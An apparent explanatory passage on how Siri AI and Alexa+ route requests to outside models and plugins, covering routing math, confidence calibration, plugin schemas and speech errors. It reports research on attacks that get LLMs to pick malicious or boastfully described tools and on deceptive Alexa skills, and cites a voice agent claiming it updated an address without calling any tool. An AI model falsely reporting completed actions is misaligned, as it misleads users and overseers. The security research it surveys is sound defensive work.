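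Apple's and Amazon's rules differ partly because the requests go to different places. Anthropic confirmed when Amazon launched Alexa+ that the assistant reaches Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running models from several companies. A switch from Nova to Claude therefore stays within Amazon's cloud, while a request to ChatGPT leaves Apple's systems for OpenAI's. Siri AI also chooses among Apple's own models without asking the user, and Apple requires the user's consent only when a request is about to go to another company.

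### When a hand-off is worth its cost

An outside model may give a better answer, but reaching it takes time, costs money and discloses the user's words to someone else. An assistant should hand over a request when

(p_out − p_own) × V > C

Here p_out is the chance that the outside model gets the request right, and p_own is the chance that the assistant's own model does. V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one. C combines the delay, expense and disclosure that the hand-off adds, measured in the same unit as V.

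Suppose a right answer has a value V of 1, and handing off the request subtracts 0.05 for delay, 0.05 for money and 0.15 for disclosure, or 0.25 in total. Suppose also that the outside model has a 0.90 chance of being right. If the assistant's own model has a 0.60 chance, the gain from handing the request over is 0.30, which exceeds 0.25, so the assistant should hand it over. If its own model has a 0.75 chance, the gain is only 0.15, so the assistant should answer by itself. The break-even point is a 0.65 chance for the assistant's own model.

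Even with the same two models, the right decision can depend on the request. If a question reveals nothing personal, C no longer includes a term for disclosure and falls to 0.10, so the hand-off is worthwhile even when the assistant's own model has a 0.75 chance of being right. The hand-off is also worthwhile at 0.75 if a right answer is twice as valuable, because the gain is then 0.15 × 2, or 0.30. A right answer might be that valuable when the question is whether a dish contains nuts and someone at the table has an allergy. For "set a timer for ten minutes", p_out is close to zero however good the outside model is, because that model can't use the device's tools.

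Disclosure is the hardest drawback for software to estimate, because it depends on the person. Suppose the gain is 0.30 and delay and money together subtract 0.10. A user who subtracts another 0.05 for disclosure would want the hand-off, and one who subtracts 0.40 would not. A router that doesn't ask has to apply one guess to both users. Siri asks, which lets each user decide but makes the wait longer.

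Researchers use similar formulas. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate model as (1 − λ)p − λc, where p is its estimated chance of being right, c is its cost on a common scale, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much cost matters. At λ = 0.5, accuracy and cost count equally, which corresponds to V = 1 above. *ConsRoute* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate penalty for delay. Neither formula has a term for disclosure, so a router tuned on either would send out a question about the user's medication as readily as a trivia question if accuracy, delay and price were the same.

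### Estimating the chance of a right answer

An assistant's maker can set V and C as policy, but the router has to estimate the two probabilities before anyone knows the right answer. One way is to train a classifier, a small model that reads the request and predicts which of the larger models will handle it well. RouteLLM (2024), an early example, used human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt, as training data.

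A classifier is fast because no model has to attempt the request first, but it can use only the request's wording. "Who won the 1998 World Cup?" and "Who won the 1998 Finnish baseball championship?" look nearly the same, yet a small model is much more likely to answer the first correctly. *Bridging On-Device and Cloud LLMs for Collaborative Reasoning* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about mathematics, where problems with similar structures can differ greatly in difficulty.

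Another way is to have the small model rate its confidence in its answer. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested this on a task from the education site Khan Academy. Three small models judged from students' conversations with an AI tutor whether each student had shown a particular piece of understanding. After each of 2,100 judgments, the model gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was correct. Burleigh compared the judgments with the majority view of three human experts and simulated a system that passed low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same company.

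Models varied widely in how well their confidence separated correct judgments from wrong ones. Burleigh measured how often a randomly chosen correct judgment came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.857, GPT-5.4 nano 0.757, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.678. When Haiku decided which cases to escalate to Claude Opus 4.6, the pair agreed with the experts almost as closely as Opus did (0.802 against 0.819, on a scale that corrects for chance), at 76 percent lower cost and with 61 percent less delay. But Haiku alone reached 0.783, so escalation could add little accuracy.

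Flash-Lite's confidence scores were misleading. It used only three different values in all 2,100 cases. Its confidence averaged 99 percent where the experts agreed and 98 percent where they split, but it was right only 89.5 percent of the time. No threshold could separate its good judgments from its bad ones well enough to match the larger model. GPT-5.4 nano, by contrast, tended to report less confidence than its accuracy justified, which could trigger unnecessary escalations.

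If a model's confidence scores are consistently too low, a router that uses a threshold can compensate by lowering the threshold. But the formula above needs scores that match the model's real chance of being correct. If a model reports 0.95 when its real chance is 0.60, the hand-off appears to gain nothing, and the assistant keeps a request that it should have sent. Speech recognition errors add to the problem. If the transcript names the wrong restaurant, the model can report high confidence in an answer that is correct for that restaurant but not for the one the user asked about.

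The router can also base its decision on a trial answer. Qiao and colleagues describe two earlier systems that work this way. FrugalGPT arranges models from cheap to expensive and has a separate classifier assess each answer, moving to the next model if the answer looks wrong. In AutoMix, the small model checks its own answer. The router can judge much more from a finished answer than from the question alone, but producing the answer takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the small model takes one second, the large one takes two, and the software escalates 30 percent of requests. The average wait is 1.6 seconds, compared with two seconds if every request went straight to the large model. But users whose requests are escalated wait three seconds, and on a smart speaker they may hear nothing during that time.

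### Routing between a device and the cloud

ConsRoute is designed to provide some of the benefit of a trial answer without the wait. A language model has to process the whole question before it can write anything, and this processing produces a set of internal numbers. Qiao and colleagues add a short phrase to the question about how consistent the small and large models' answers will be, then feed the resulting numbers to a tiny predictor, which estimates how closely the device's answer would agree with a stronger model's. If the predicted agreement is high enough, the request stays on the device. Otherwise, it goes to a medium-sized model on a nearby server or a large one in the cloud. The threshold varies with the kind of question, since a rough answer does less harm in casual conversation than in arithmetic.

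The researchers ran models of 1.7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on three classes of hardware, connected by a simulated network. The system kept at least 95 percent of the cloud model's performance with 60 to 65 percent of the delay and about 70 percent of the cost. When they simulated a bad connection, the system adjusted its thresholds and kept more requests on the device, which cut the average delay but modestly lowered accuracy.

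They also tried asking the small model where to send each question. On a set of school mathematics problems, letting it reason about the choice first took 1,868 milliseconds per request, compared with 21 for the predictor, and was slightly less accurate (86.4 percent compared with 87.9). In a voice assistant, this method would delay the start of each answer by almost two seconds.

One weakness of ConsRoute is that much of its training rewards agreement with the larger model. Two models can agree on a wrong answer, and the device would then keep the request even though its answer is wrong.

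Fang and colleagues trained a small model to call a cloud model when it needed help. During training, the small model earned the largest reward for solving a problem alone and a smaller one for calling the cloud model if the cloud model got the answer right. This favored calling the cloud model only when the small model was likely to fail alone. They also controlled the mix of training problems, because a model that sees too many problems beyond its ability may learn to pass every problem on.

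They tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the device and DeepSeek-R1 in the cloud, and allowed at most 30 percent of problems to go to the cloud. The averages over five sets of mathematics problems were:

| Who answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The device's model alone | 43.7% |
| The cloud model for a random share of problems | 58.2% |
| The cloud model for problems that a trained classifier picks | 60.8% |
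| The cloud model when the device's model asks for help | 66.7% |
| The cloud model for everything | 93.8% |

Most of the classifier's apparent success came from having access to the cloud at all, since it beat random selection by only 2.6 points. The model that learned to ask beat random selection by 8.5 points, but not all of the difference comes from better routing, because the training also changed how well the small model solved problems by itself. With the original small model, even perfect selection could not have gone above 73.7 percent, because sending 30 percent of the problems to the cloud can add at most 30 points. The order was the same with a second device model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, where random selection scored 53.0 percent, the classifier 54.1 and the model that asked 61.7.

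Mathematics suits this method because software can check answers and assign rewards automatically. Nobody has such a check for "what should I write in a card to my boss?", and voice assistants get many requests like this. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need a reliable way to score quality.

### How far routers are from a perfect choice

Larger comparisons suggest that better classifiers alone won't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the simplest methods looks up similar past questions and favors the models that answered them correctly. It came within 0.06 points of the best average. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would pick a model with the right answer whenever one exists.

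Most of that gap comes from questions that only a few models can answer. The routers had learned which models are strong in general and kept choosing them, even when a usually weaker model was right. The researchers then increased the training data more than tenfold, used a larger model to process the questions, and trained all parts of the router together, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points. They conclude that routers probably need more information than the question itself, such as the beginning of a model's attempt at an answer. This fits Fang and colleagues' finding, since their small model starts on a problem before deciding whether to pass it on.

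A perfect router is a demanding standard because it requires the answers in advance. Developers might care more about whether routing beats sending every request to the best available model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. According to figures collected in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best single model among 20 small ones averaged 68.0 percent, the best router reached 71.9 percent, and a perfect router would have reached 91.6 percent.

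Li and colleagues also tested routing among 13 leading models of the time, including GPT-5, the strongest. The best routing methods were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Several other methods did not match its accuracy at any cost. The commercial router OpenRouter, which chose from its own, larger pool of models, scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5. So Amazon's routing among Nova and Claude may well save time and money, but routing alone is not evidence that an assistant's answers are better than those of one good model.

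### Routing over a whole conversation

These studies mostly treat each request separately. In a conversation, an early choice affects later ones because only the model that handled the first turns has the context. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes routing between a device and the cloud as a choice based on a guess about how hard a request will be, with effects that carry over into later turns. Switching models means sending the accumulated context to the new one, so it takes more data as the conversation grows. Sending a summary would take less data but lose details.

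Suppose a user plans a birthday dinner with the small model on a phone. The first question is easy, so the router keeps it on the device. By the tenth turn, the user wants a seating plan that keeps two cousins apart, puts the grandparents near the door and leaves room for a wheelchair. In invented numbers again, the cloud model would improve the chance of a good plan by 0.30, but the penalty for sending the conversation has risen from 0.25 to 0.35 because it now includes nine turns of family history. The penalty exceeds the benefit, so a router that considers only the current turn will leave the seating plan with the small model. A router that accounted for later turns might have moved the conversation to the cloud at the start, when there was little to send, but it would then have disclosed the whole conversation for a hard question that might never have come.

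## Plugins: how outside services register, get picked and get impersonated

An assistant can hand a request only to a service that its software already has on record. That record and the connection behind it make up a plugin. Whatever the maker calls it, a plugin has to supply five things:

- a name that the user can say or see
- a description of what the plugin can do
- the inputs that each action needs
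- a way to sign in, so that the service can find the user's account
- a form for the results, so that the assistant can speak or display them

The book_table definition already includes a description and the inputs. To become a plugin, it would also need a name for the restaurant service, a link to the user's account there, and an agreed format for replies such as "nothing at seven, one table at a quarter past".

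The original Alexa found a skill mainly by its spoken name, so an impostor could register a name that sounded like another skill's. In the newer schemes, a language model relies much more on a plugin's written description, so an impostor may only need to write a more persuasive one.

### Alexa skills

To publish an Alexa skill, a developer picks an invocation name, the phrase users say to open it. The developer also defines intents, slots and sample utterances, which describe the skill and its inputs. If the service needs an account, the user signs in once on the service's own page, and Alexa attaches a token to each request so the service can recognize the user. The skill returns text, which Alexa speaks in its usual voice unless the developer specifies another.

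When a user says, "Alexa, ask Table Finder to get us in at seven," Alexa matches "Table Finder" to a skill, then compares the rest of the sentence with that skill's sample phrases. The user chooses the company by naming it, so its rivals' descriptions of themselves don't affect the choice. But the method depends on the speech recognizer identifying the name correctly, and Amazon did not require invocation names to be unique. From 2017, Alexa also enabled many skills automatically when a user asked for them, so people could start using a skill without seeing its page in the store.

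### App Intents and fixed schemas

Apple's plugins come inside apps. Apple's *App Intents* describes three building blocks. An app intent is an action, such as playing a song; an app entity is a type of content, such as songs or albums; and an app enum is a fixed set of values. When the developer builds the app, the compiler generates the information that Siri needs to find and use them. Unlike an Alexa intent, an app intent is part of the app's own code, and the operating system can run it. Users usually don't need a separate sign-in, because they have already signed in to the app.

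Before Siri AI, an app usually reached Siri through an App Shortcut, a set phrase that includes the app's name. In Elite Hoops, Morgan's app for basketball coaches, a coach can say "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri then asks for the team, name, position and jersey number (Morgan, 2026, *Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains*). An app can have at most ten of these shortcuts, according to *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, a thread on Apple's developer forum.

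In June 2026 Apple added app schemas, templates for common actions and content such as messages and calendar events. Apple (2026) told developers in a Q&A session that month that an app had to adopt a schema to work with Siri AI's new abilities. Apple's engineers had written sample phrases and trained the model for each schema, so "message Dan that I'm late" should work equally well in any messaging app that uses the matching schema.

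Apps that fit no schema had few options. Apple's own sample code includes a hiking app whose content is trails, and a developer in the forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* pointed out that no schema covered trails. A user of that app could not ask Siri AI to compare two trails. Apple suggested using either a general search schema, which lets Siri open an app at its search results, or the old App Shortcuts. Another developer asked why Apple didn't let apps describe their abilities in plain text files, as Claude does.

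When several apps use the same schema, Siri can choose between them based on the user's habits. An app can report actions the user takes by tapping, and the system keeps a temporary record of them. If someone always writes to a coworker in one messaging app, Siri should learn to use that app for the coworker instead of trying Apple's Messages. Developers cannot get their app chosen in that case through better wording.

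### What the iOS 27.3 beta opened

Five months later Apple did much of what the developers had asked for. The beta of November 3, 2026 includes a preview in which any app can offer its own actions to Siri AI, whether or not they fit a schema. The developer marks an app intent as a tool, and Siri's model can then call it. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions, which were mostly enthusiastic. The developer Anders Borum described the change as mapping tool calling to app intents, and called it obvious but hard.

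A coach can now ask Siri to "add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops", giving Maya's position and number and asking to see the team afterward, all in the same request. Siri would find the Tigers among the app's entities, then call the action that creates a player and the one that opens a team. Morgan describes this as the intended behavior, not as a test result. A developer could already chain such steps in a shortcut, but had to arrange them in advance.

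Apple told developers that week that an app can offer at most 40 tools and that requests using them run on Private Cloud Compute, according to *Notes from Apple’s Siri AI Labs* (Voorhees, 2026). Apple still recommends using a schema where one fits, because it has already tested the schemas with Siri.

For complicated tasks, developers can also add App Skills. An App Skill has nothing to do with an Alexa skill. It is a text file with a name, a short description, and instructions for using the app's actions together, and it can lead Siri through as many as 32 tool calls. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, found the mechanism in the beta's code:

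1. Siri's planning software receives a list of the available skills, with only their names and descriptions.
2. If a description fits the request, a tool named view_skill loads that skill's instructions.
3. Siri follows the instructions, which can specify which action to use at each step, in what order, and what to avoid.
4. Another tool returns the skill's result, or a further question for the user.

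This arrangement keeps the prompt short, since Siri doesn't need to load every app's full instructions for every request. It also makes the one-sentence description very important, because Siri may never load the instructions if the description is poor. In a sample skill for Elite Hoops, Morgan uses the description to cover finding, reviewing and sharing plays, drills and practice plans. Morgan uses the longer instructions to tell Siri to ask which item the coach means when that isn't clear, and to add to existing notes unless the coach wants to replace them.

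Two apps can also fit the same request even when their developers describe them honestly. Suppose a user who coaches basketball and plays the cello asks, "What did I write down after yesterday's practice?" The request could fit both a basketball app and a music-practice app. Siri would have to use other evidence, such as which app is open, or ask the user.

Apple relies on that kind of evidence when a user leaves out an app's name. According to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026), the user can omit the name for certain actions if the app is open, shows an ongoing activity, or is already part of the conversation. For example, Siri can send "change the ride address" to the ride-sharing app whose car is on its way. Apple has not publicly explained how Siri chooses between two installed apps when neither is in use.

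None of this has reached ordinary users yet. Apple plans to accept apps with the new tools and skills in spring 2027 and has not yet published the final terms and policies. Siri AI is still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union.

### Alexa+ add-ons

Plugins for Alexa+ are called add-ons. According to Amazon's *Build for Alexa+*, only select partners can join the program, and they work directly with Amazon's staff. Partners can use either of two kits to connect a service.

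The Category SDK covers six kinds of service: restaurant reservations, food ordering, ride booking, home services, local booking and ticketing. Each partner connects its existing systems to a conversation Amazon designed, with features such as seat selection and a shopping cart that updates as the customer talks. Amazon can improve the conversation for every partner at once. As with Apple's schemas, the platform defines the task and the outside company implements it.

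The MCP toolkit is for everything else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a service describe its tools to a language model and receive calls to them. The service does this through a program called an MCP server. Many companies have already built one for chatbots or coding agents, and Amazon announced in July 2026 that they could bring those tools to Alexa+ (*Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences*, 2026). Amazon's software inspects the server, proposes how to connect it, and generates an add-on that the partner can try in a simulator. It also produces the sign-in code, a set of tests, and a manifest (a file that declares what the add-on contains). Canva, Lyft, Priceline and other companies planned to start building this way later in 2026.

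Customers can browse add-ons in a store, but Alexa can also suggest one unprompted. Amazon calls this Natural Discovery and advertises it to partners with the words "No name recognition required." In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks about a problem with a washing machine, and Alexa suggests finding a repairer through Thumbtack, a home services marketplace the customer didn't mention and may not have heard of. Amazon says these suggestions are based on the customer's context and intent, but doesn't say how Alexa chooses between two companies that could both send a repairer.

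Amazon also promises "No handoffs and no link-outs", meaning the customer never has to leave Alexa for another app or website, though the booking details still have to reach the other company.

| | Alexa skills | App Intents, with the 27.3 preview | Alexa+ add-ons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Any developer, after Amazon's review | Any app developer; App Store release planned for spring 2027 | Select partners |
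| Main way in | The spoken invocation name | A schema, a tool's description, or the app in use | The customer's intent and context, or the store |
| Description and inputs | Sample utterances, intents and slots | App intents and entities, plus optional App Skills | Amazon's category design, or the tools of an MCP server |
| Sign-in | Account linking | Usually the app's own | Code that Amazon's tools generate |
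| Results | Text for Alexa to speak | Data, spoken text or a small display | Speech and displays fitted to each device |

The table doesn't show how plugins reach users, which matters for impersonation. An Apple plugin normally gets onto a phone because someone installed the app. An Alexa skill could start working when Alexa recognized its name, and an Alexa+ add-on can appear as a suggestion, so Amazon's users depend more on Amazon's decisions about which companies to admit.

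### Names that sound alike

Researchers found the weakness of spoken names soon after skills became popular. In 2018 Deepak Kumar (not the Amazon researcher who described the skills kit) and colleagues at the University of Illinois published *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*. They played Alexa 11,460 recordings of 60 Americans speaking 188 different words. They played each recording about 50 times, and Alexa got the word right 68.9 percent of the time.

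Alexa misheard some words the same way again and again, so an attacker could predict the wrong name and register it in advance. The researchers looked for existing skills with such words in their names and built look-alikes in a test environment, where no real customer could reach them. For "Boil an Egg", for example, they built "Boyle an Egg". Alexa opened the look-alike at least once for 25 of the 27 skills they tried.

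"At least once" is a weak standard, and a recognizer has less context for single words than for a whole sentence. Still, the method required no access to the device and no mistake by the user. Some errors were also more common among particular groups of speakers, so an attacker could choose a name that mostly affected people with one accent.

Nan Zhang and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills* (2019), showed that an impostor could also exploit polite phrasing. A customer of Capital One, an American bank, might say "open Capital One, please". If someone had registered a skill called "capital one please", Alexa could open that skill instead of the bank's, because it favored the longest matching name. In the researchers' survey of 156 users of Amazon's or Google's speakers, more than a quarter said they had opened a skill they did not intend to.

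The same paper describes how a malicious skill could deceive a user who has already opened it. The skill could say goodbye but silently keep listening, or it could pretend to have switched to another skill when the user asked for one. The light on an Echo shows whether a session is still open, but 78 percent of the people surveyed did not use it to check. A spoken transfer has no equivalent of a browser's address bar to show which skill is running, so the user has to rely on what the voice says. Amazon and Google both acknowledged the findings.

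### What Amazon's review let through

Amazon reviews a skill before publishing it. Long Cheng and colleagues tested that review in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). They submitted 234 skills that broke Amazon's content rules, and withdrew each one after it passed so that customers would not use it. Amazon eventually approved them all, 193 on the first attempt and 41 after resubmission. Google's review of the equivalent plugins for its assistant was stricter, but still approved 148 of 381.

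A skill's code usually runs on the developer's own server, where Amazon cannot inspect it. A reviewer can talk to the skill and read its sample sentences, but the server can respond differently later. Christopher Lentzsch and colleagues confirmed this in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021) by changing what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. They also managed to publish skills under the names of well-known companies, because Amazon did not check that the developer belonged to the company.

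Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from Amazon's stores in seven countries. In the American store, nearly 10,000 skills shared an invocation name with another skill. Of the skills that asked for permission to use sensitive data, 23.3 percent had privacy policies that did not fully disclose that use. Yet the team found no substantial abuse of look-alike names. The attacks worked when researchers tried them, but few criminals seem to have used them, perhaps because most skills gave them little to steal. An assistant that can pay with a stored card is a more attractive target.

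### Whether users can tell who is speaking

A user can catch an impostor only if they know that another company might be involved. David Major and colleagues surveyed 237 people for *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2021) and found that participants often mistook outside skills for Alexa's own functions. Many did not realize that other companies ran skills.

People who used Alexa more often were more likely to mistake an outside skill for part of Alexa. The survey cannot show why, but a plausible explanation is that frequent users hear the same voice answer every kind of request and come to assume that every answer is Alexa's. If so, the smoother conversations that Amazon now promises will make the mistake more common.

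These five studies describe Alexa between 2018 and 2021, so their numbers don't measure Alexa+. Speech recognition has improved since then, and an attacker can no longer simply register an add-on, because Amazon chooses the partners. Amazon's add-on documentation also has a section on certification. Google closed its program for outside voice apps in 2023. But older Alexa skills still work, so the spoken-name system remains in use alongside its successor.

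### Descriptions that win the model's choice

A model that picks tools by description doesn't have to match a spoken name against a list of thousands, so a sound-alike name such as "Boyle an Egg" is much less effective. Developers instead compete to be picked through the descriptions they write of their own products.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025), Kazem Faghih and colleagues tested how a tool's description affects how often a model uses it. They gave a model two tools that did the same job, one with its original description and one with an edited description. The edits added advertising-style language, such as confident claims about the tool's quality or maintenance. With some combinations of edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the tool with the edited description more than ten times as often as the other.

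If two booking services competed on those terms and the model always picked one or the other, the plainly described service would get less than one booking in eleven, even with identical tables and prices. The researchers extended the comparison to 17 models and found that the effect of each edit varied between them. A developer who wanted to exploit this might therefore have to tune the text for each assistant, much as websites tune their pages for search engines.

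A model's choice between tools can be unfair even when no provider cheats. In *BiasBusters* (2025), Thierry Blankenstein and colleagues offered seven models groups of equivalent tools from different providers. Some models repeatedly chose the same provider, and others favored tools that came earlier in the list. The best predictor of the choice was how closely the tool's name and description matched the wording of the request, and changing the descriptions shifted the choices. Extra training on text about one provider also made a model favor that provider, which suggests that a famous company may have an advantage even before it writes a description of its tool.

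An attacker can use the same preference to get a harmful tool chosen. Kanghua Mo and colleagues (*Attractive Metadata Attack*, 2025) gave malicious tools names and descriptions worded to make a model likely to choose them. The text contained no hidden commands and resembled ordinary marketing, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find little in it. In ten simulated settings, the models called the malicious tools 81 to 95 percent of the time. Warnings in the prompt and a second program that audited the agent did not stop the attack.

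When there are many tools, software has to narrow the list before the model chooses one. If a phone has ten apps with 40 tools each, for example, Siri can't sensibly put all 400 definitions in one prompt. Jiawen Shi and colleagues (2025) studied systems that work in these two steps and found that a single malicious entry in the collection could be written to get through the initial search and then be chosen by the model. The six defenses they tried were insufficient.

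All four studies used test setups in which the malicious or edited tool was already available. None tested Siri AI, where someone has to install the app, or Alexa+, where Amazon has to admit the partner. Many of the models they tested are now well behind the best. Boastful descriptions may have less effect on a stronger model, but it still can't determine which of two restaurant services is more reliable from their descriptions, because they don't contain that information.

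### Which remedies fit which deception

Store review can stop a false or plainly manipulative description if the reviewer sees the text the model will receive. Apple has an advantage here because its App Intents information comes from the compiler and App Skills are files inside the app, so a developer who changes them ordinarily has to submit a new version, whereas an MCP server can change its list of tools at any time. Amazon could make the reviewed manifest binding and reject anything the server adds later, but whether it does is unclear from its public description of the toolkit. Neither company's review can control what an outside server does after a call, a limitation that Lentzsch and colleagues exploited.

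Fixed schemas limit persuasive wording. If Apple defines what "send a message" means and supplies the sample phrases, a messaging app's developer has much less room to praise it. The assistant can then choose between apps based on the user's habits. The drawback is that users can't ask a hiking app about trails if no schema covers them. When Apple opened Siri AI to custom tools in November, it gave developers the freedom they wanted, including over the descriptions. Amazon's Category SDK uses fixed schemas for its six kinds of service, while its MCP toolkit leaves the partner in control. The case for a fixed schema is strong for common paid tasks, such as ordering food, because the companies do nearly the same thing and have good reason to compete on wording.

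Where custom descriptions are necessary, the assistant can give them less influence. Blankenstein and colleagues propose first selecting every tool that can do the job, then picking one at random. In their tests, this greatly reduced the bias while still covering most tasks. Random choice suits interchangeable services such as currency conversion, but few people want a ride from a randomly chosen company. For rides, the assistant could use the company the customer used last time, compare actual prices, or ask. It could also record which tools complete their tasks, since a developer can't improve that record by editing the tool's description.

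If Amazon had verified that developers worked for the companies they named, Lentzsch and colleagues could not have published under famous names. But a real company with a verified name can still exaggerate in its description, and verification helps only if the user sees or hears the name. Apple says that Siri can show an app's content "with attribution back to your app", and 9to5Mac's *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* describes Siri asking for permission before it read a car's battery level from Tessie, an app for Tesla owners. A person who wanted the official Tesla app could notice the difference at that point.

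Permission matters most for actions that are hard to reverse. Apple's *App Intents updates* describes how developers can mark content as shared or public, so that the system can ask for confirmation before a destructive or sensitive action on it. Because developers supply the marking themselves, this protects better against honest mistakes than against a dishonest developer.

Apple was also reported to be planning a different voice for each outside model in Siri. This would address the confusion that Major and colleagues found. It would also make one of Zhang's deceptions harder, because a user falsely told that they were back with Siri would still hear the outside model's voice. For this to work, Apple would have to assign the voices and keep outside companies from using Siri's.

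A separate voice suits delegation and transfer, where the outside model writes what the user hears. In a tool call, Siri's own model writes the sentence, so a change of voice would be misleading even though another company supplied the facts. A voice also can't help someone reading the answer on a screen, and the user hears it only after the question has been sent, too late to keep it private. People could probably learn two or three voices for a few large models, but they couldn't be expected to learn one for each of several dozen shops and booking services. For those, a spoken name would identify the source more clearly, as in "OpenTable has a table at a quarter past seven".

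## Errors and delays that speech and hand-offs add

A request to book a table can fail even when the plugin is genuine, well described and right for the job. An assistant's reliability is the share of requests that end in the right action or answer within an acceptable time. A correct answer that arrives after the user has given up counts as a failure, and so does confirming a booking that was never made.

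### Where a request can fail

Suppose someone in a noisy kitchen says "book a table for four near the office at seven". The request can go wrong in six ways:

1. **Misheard words.** The speech recognizer writes "eleven" for "seven".
2. **Wrong route.** The assistant sends the request to a general chatbot, which recommends restaurants and books nothing.
3. **Wrong tool.** The request reaches the booking service, but the model calls the function that searches for tables instead of the one that books them.
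4. **Wrong arguments.** The model calls the right function with the user's home address instead of the office's.
5. **Wrong outside answer.** The service offers a table from an out-of-date list, or an outside model recommends a restaurant that closed last year.
6. **False report of success.** The booking fails, and the assistant says that the table is reserved.

An attacker can cause several of these deliberately, but all of them also happen by accident.

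Luu Tran, one of the engineers who rebuilt Alexa with language models, said in the talk transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025* that a request sent to the wrong service is "super hard to recover downstream". The service that receives it usually has no function that could fulfill it.

Tran's team first tried to improve accuracy by adding examples of correct calls to the model's prompt, with another example whenever they found a bug. Eventually accuracy fell, because the prompt had become too long and some of the examples contradicted each other. Background information had similar side effects. A list of the lights in the house helped the model with "turn on the lights" but made it worse at playing music. Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one kind of request caused trouble in another. In the end, the team removed many of the examples and redesigned the functions so that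 their purpose was clear without examples.

The last kind of failure, in which the assistant confirms an action that wasn't completed correctly, is the hardest for a user to notice. Tran described a model that might hallucinate 67 speakers in a home with five, then "play" music on one that doesn't exist. OpenAI warns developers that "a natural-sounding confirmation does not prove the correct backend actions were completed." The service may also reject a well-formed call, as Xu and colleagues point out, or the user may never have authorized the call.

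### How errors multiply

Suppose a request has to pass through five stages, each of which is right 95 percent of the time, and a failure at one stage has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If a request passes through five stages, each right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, nearly one request in four fails. If a hand-off adds a sixth stage with the same accuracy, the share of requests handled correctly falls from 77 to 74 percent. For five stages to get 95 percent of requests right overall, each would have to be right about 99 percent of the time.

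In practice, the stages are not independent. A noisy kitchen makes transcription errors more likely, and a garbled transcript makes every later choice harder. When failures fall on the same requests, fewer requests fail overall. If each of five stages fails on 5 percent of requests, 95 percent of requests succeed when the failures overlap completely and 75 percent succeed when they don't overlap at all. The 77 percent figure is therefore close to the worst case for stages of this quality, as long as nothing repairs the errors.

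Later stages can repair some of these errors. If the recognizer writes "book a table for for", a language model can work out that the second "for" is a number. If the transcript asks for a table at eleven, the booking service may reply that the restaurant closes at ten, giving the assistant a reason to check the time with the user. If later stages repaired half of the failures in the example, reliability would rise from 77 to about 89 percent.

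To correct an error, a system needs information that contradicts it, and a hand-off can omit that information. The assistant may have a calendar entry for dinner at 7 pm, but the booking service receives only the time sent in the request. An outside model that takes over mid-conversation can also lack the earlier turns.

### Spoken requests compared with typed ones

Researchers can measure the effect of speech by giving a model the same task twice, once typed and once spoken. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this by having software read typed requests aloud in different voices, with background noise added, while keeping the available tools and the correct calls the same. On a collection of conversations called Confetti, speech lowered scores by 1.8 percentage points for Qwen3-Omni and 4.8 points for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Most often, the model had misunderstood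 a value it needed for an argument.

Confetti scores conversations turn by turn, so even small losses can add up over a phone call with many turns. If each of eight turns carried an extra 4.8 percent chance of an unrepaired error, about a third of calls would have at least one.

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on whole calls. A language model with a synthetic voice played a customer who wanted to return a purchase, change a flight or sort out a phone bill. The voice agent had the company's rules and tools, and both sides could talk at once. A call passed only if the company's database ended in the correct state and the agent had told the customer everything it needed to.

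On the 278 tasks, GPT-5 passed 85 percent when it worked in text and could reason before answering. Three voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31 to 51 percent with clear American speech and no background noise. With varied accents, noise and interruptions, they passed 26 to 38 percent.

Speech accounts for only part of the gap between 85 and 51 percent, because GPT-5 was also a stronger model than any of the three voice models. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before it answers, passed 54 percent, only 3 points more than the best voice model on clean audio. Later results also suggest that much of the gap came from a lack of reasoning. Sierra, the customer-service company behind the benchmark, reports in *𝜏-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30 percent for a model from August 2025 to 67 percent for one from April 2026. The biggest jump, 29 points in about two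 months, came when xAI released a voice model that reasons.

Ray and colleagues also had two people examine 91 failed calls and identify the first critical error in each. The first group contained 43 failures on tasks that text models could do but most voice models could not, even with clean audio. The first error was faulty reasoning in 13 of these calls, mishearing in 10, and a made-up claim or action in 6. The simulated customer caused nine of the other failures, and the rest came from timeouts and silence. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. The second group contained 48 failures on tasks that most voice models could do with clean audio but not with realistic audio. Mishearing was the first error in 16 of these calls, and faulty reasoning in another 16.

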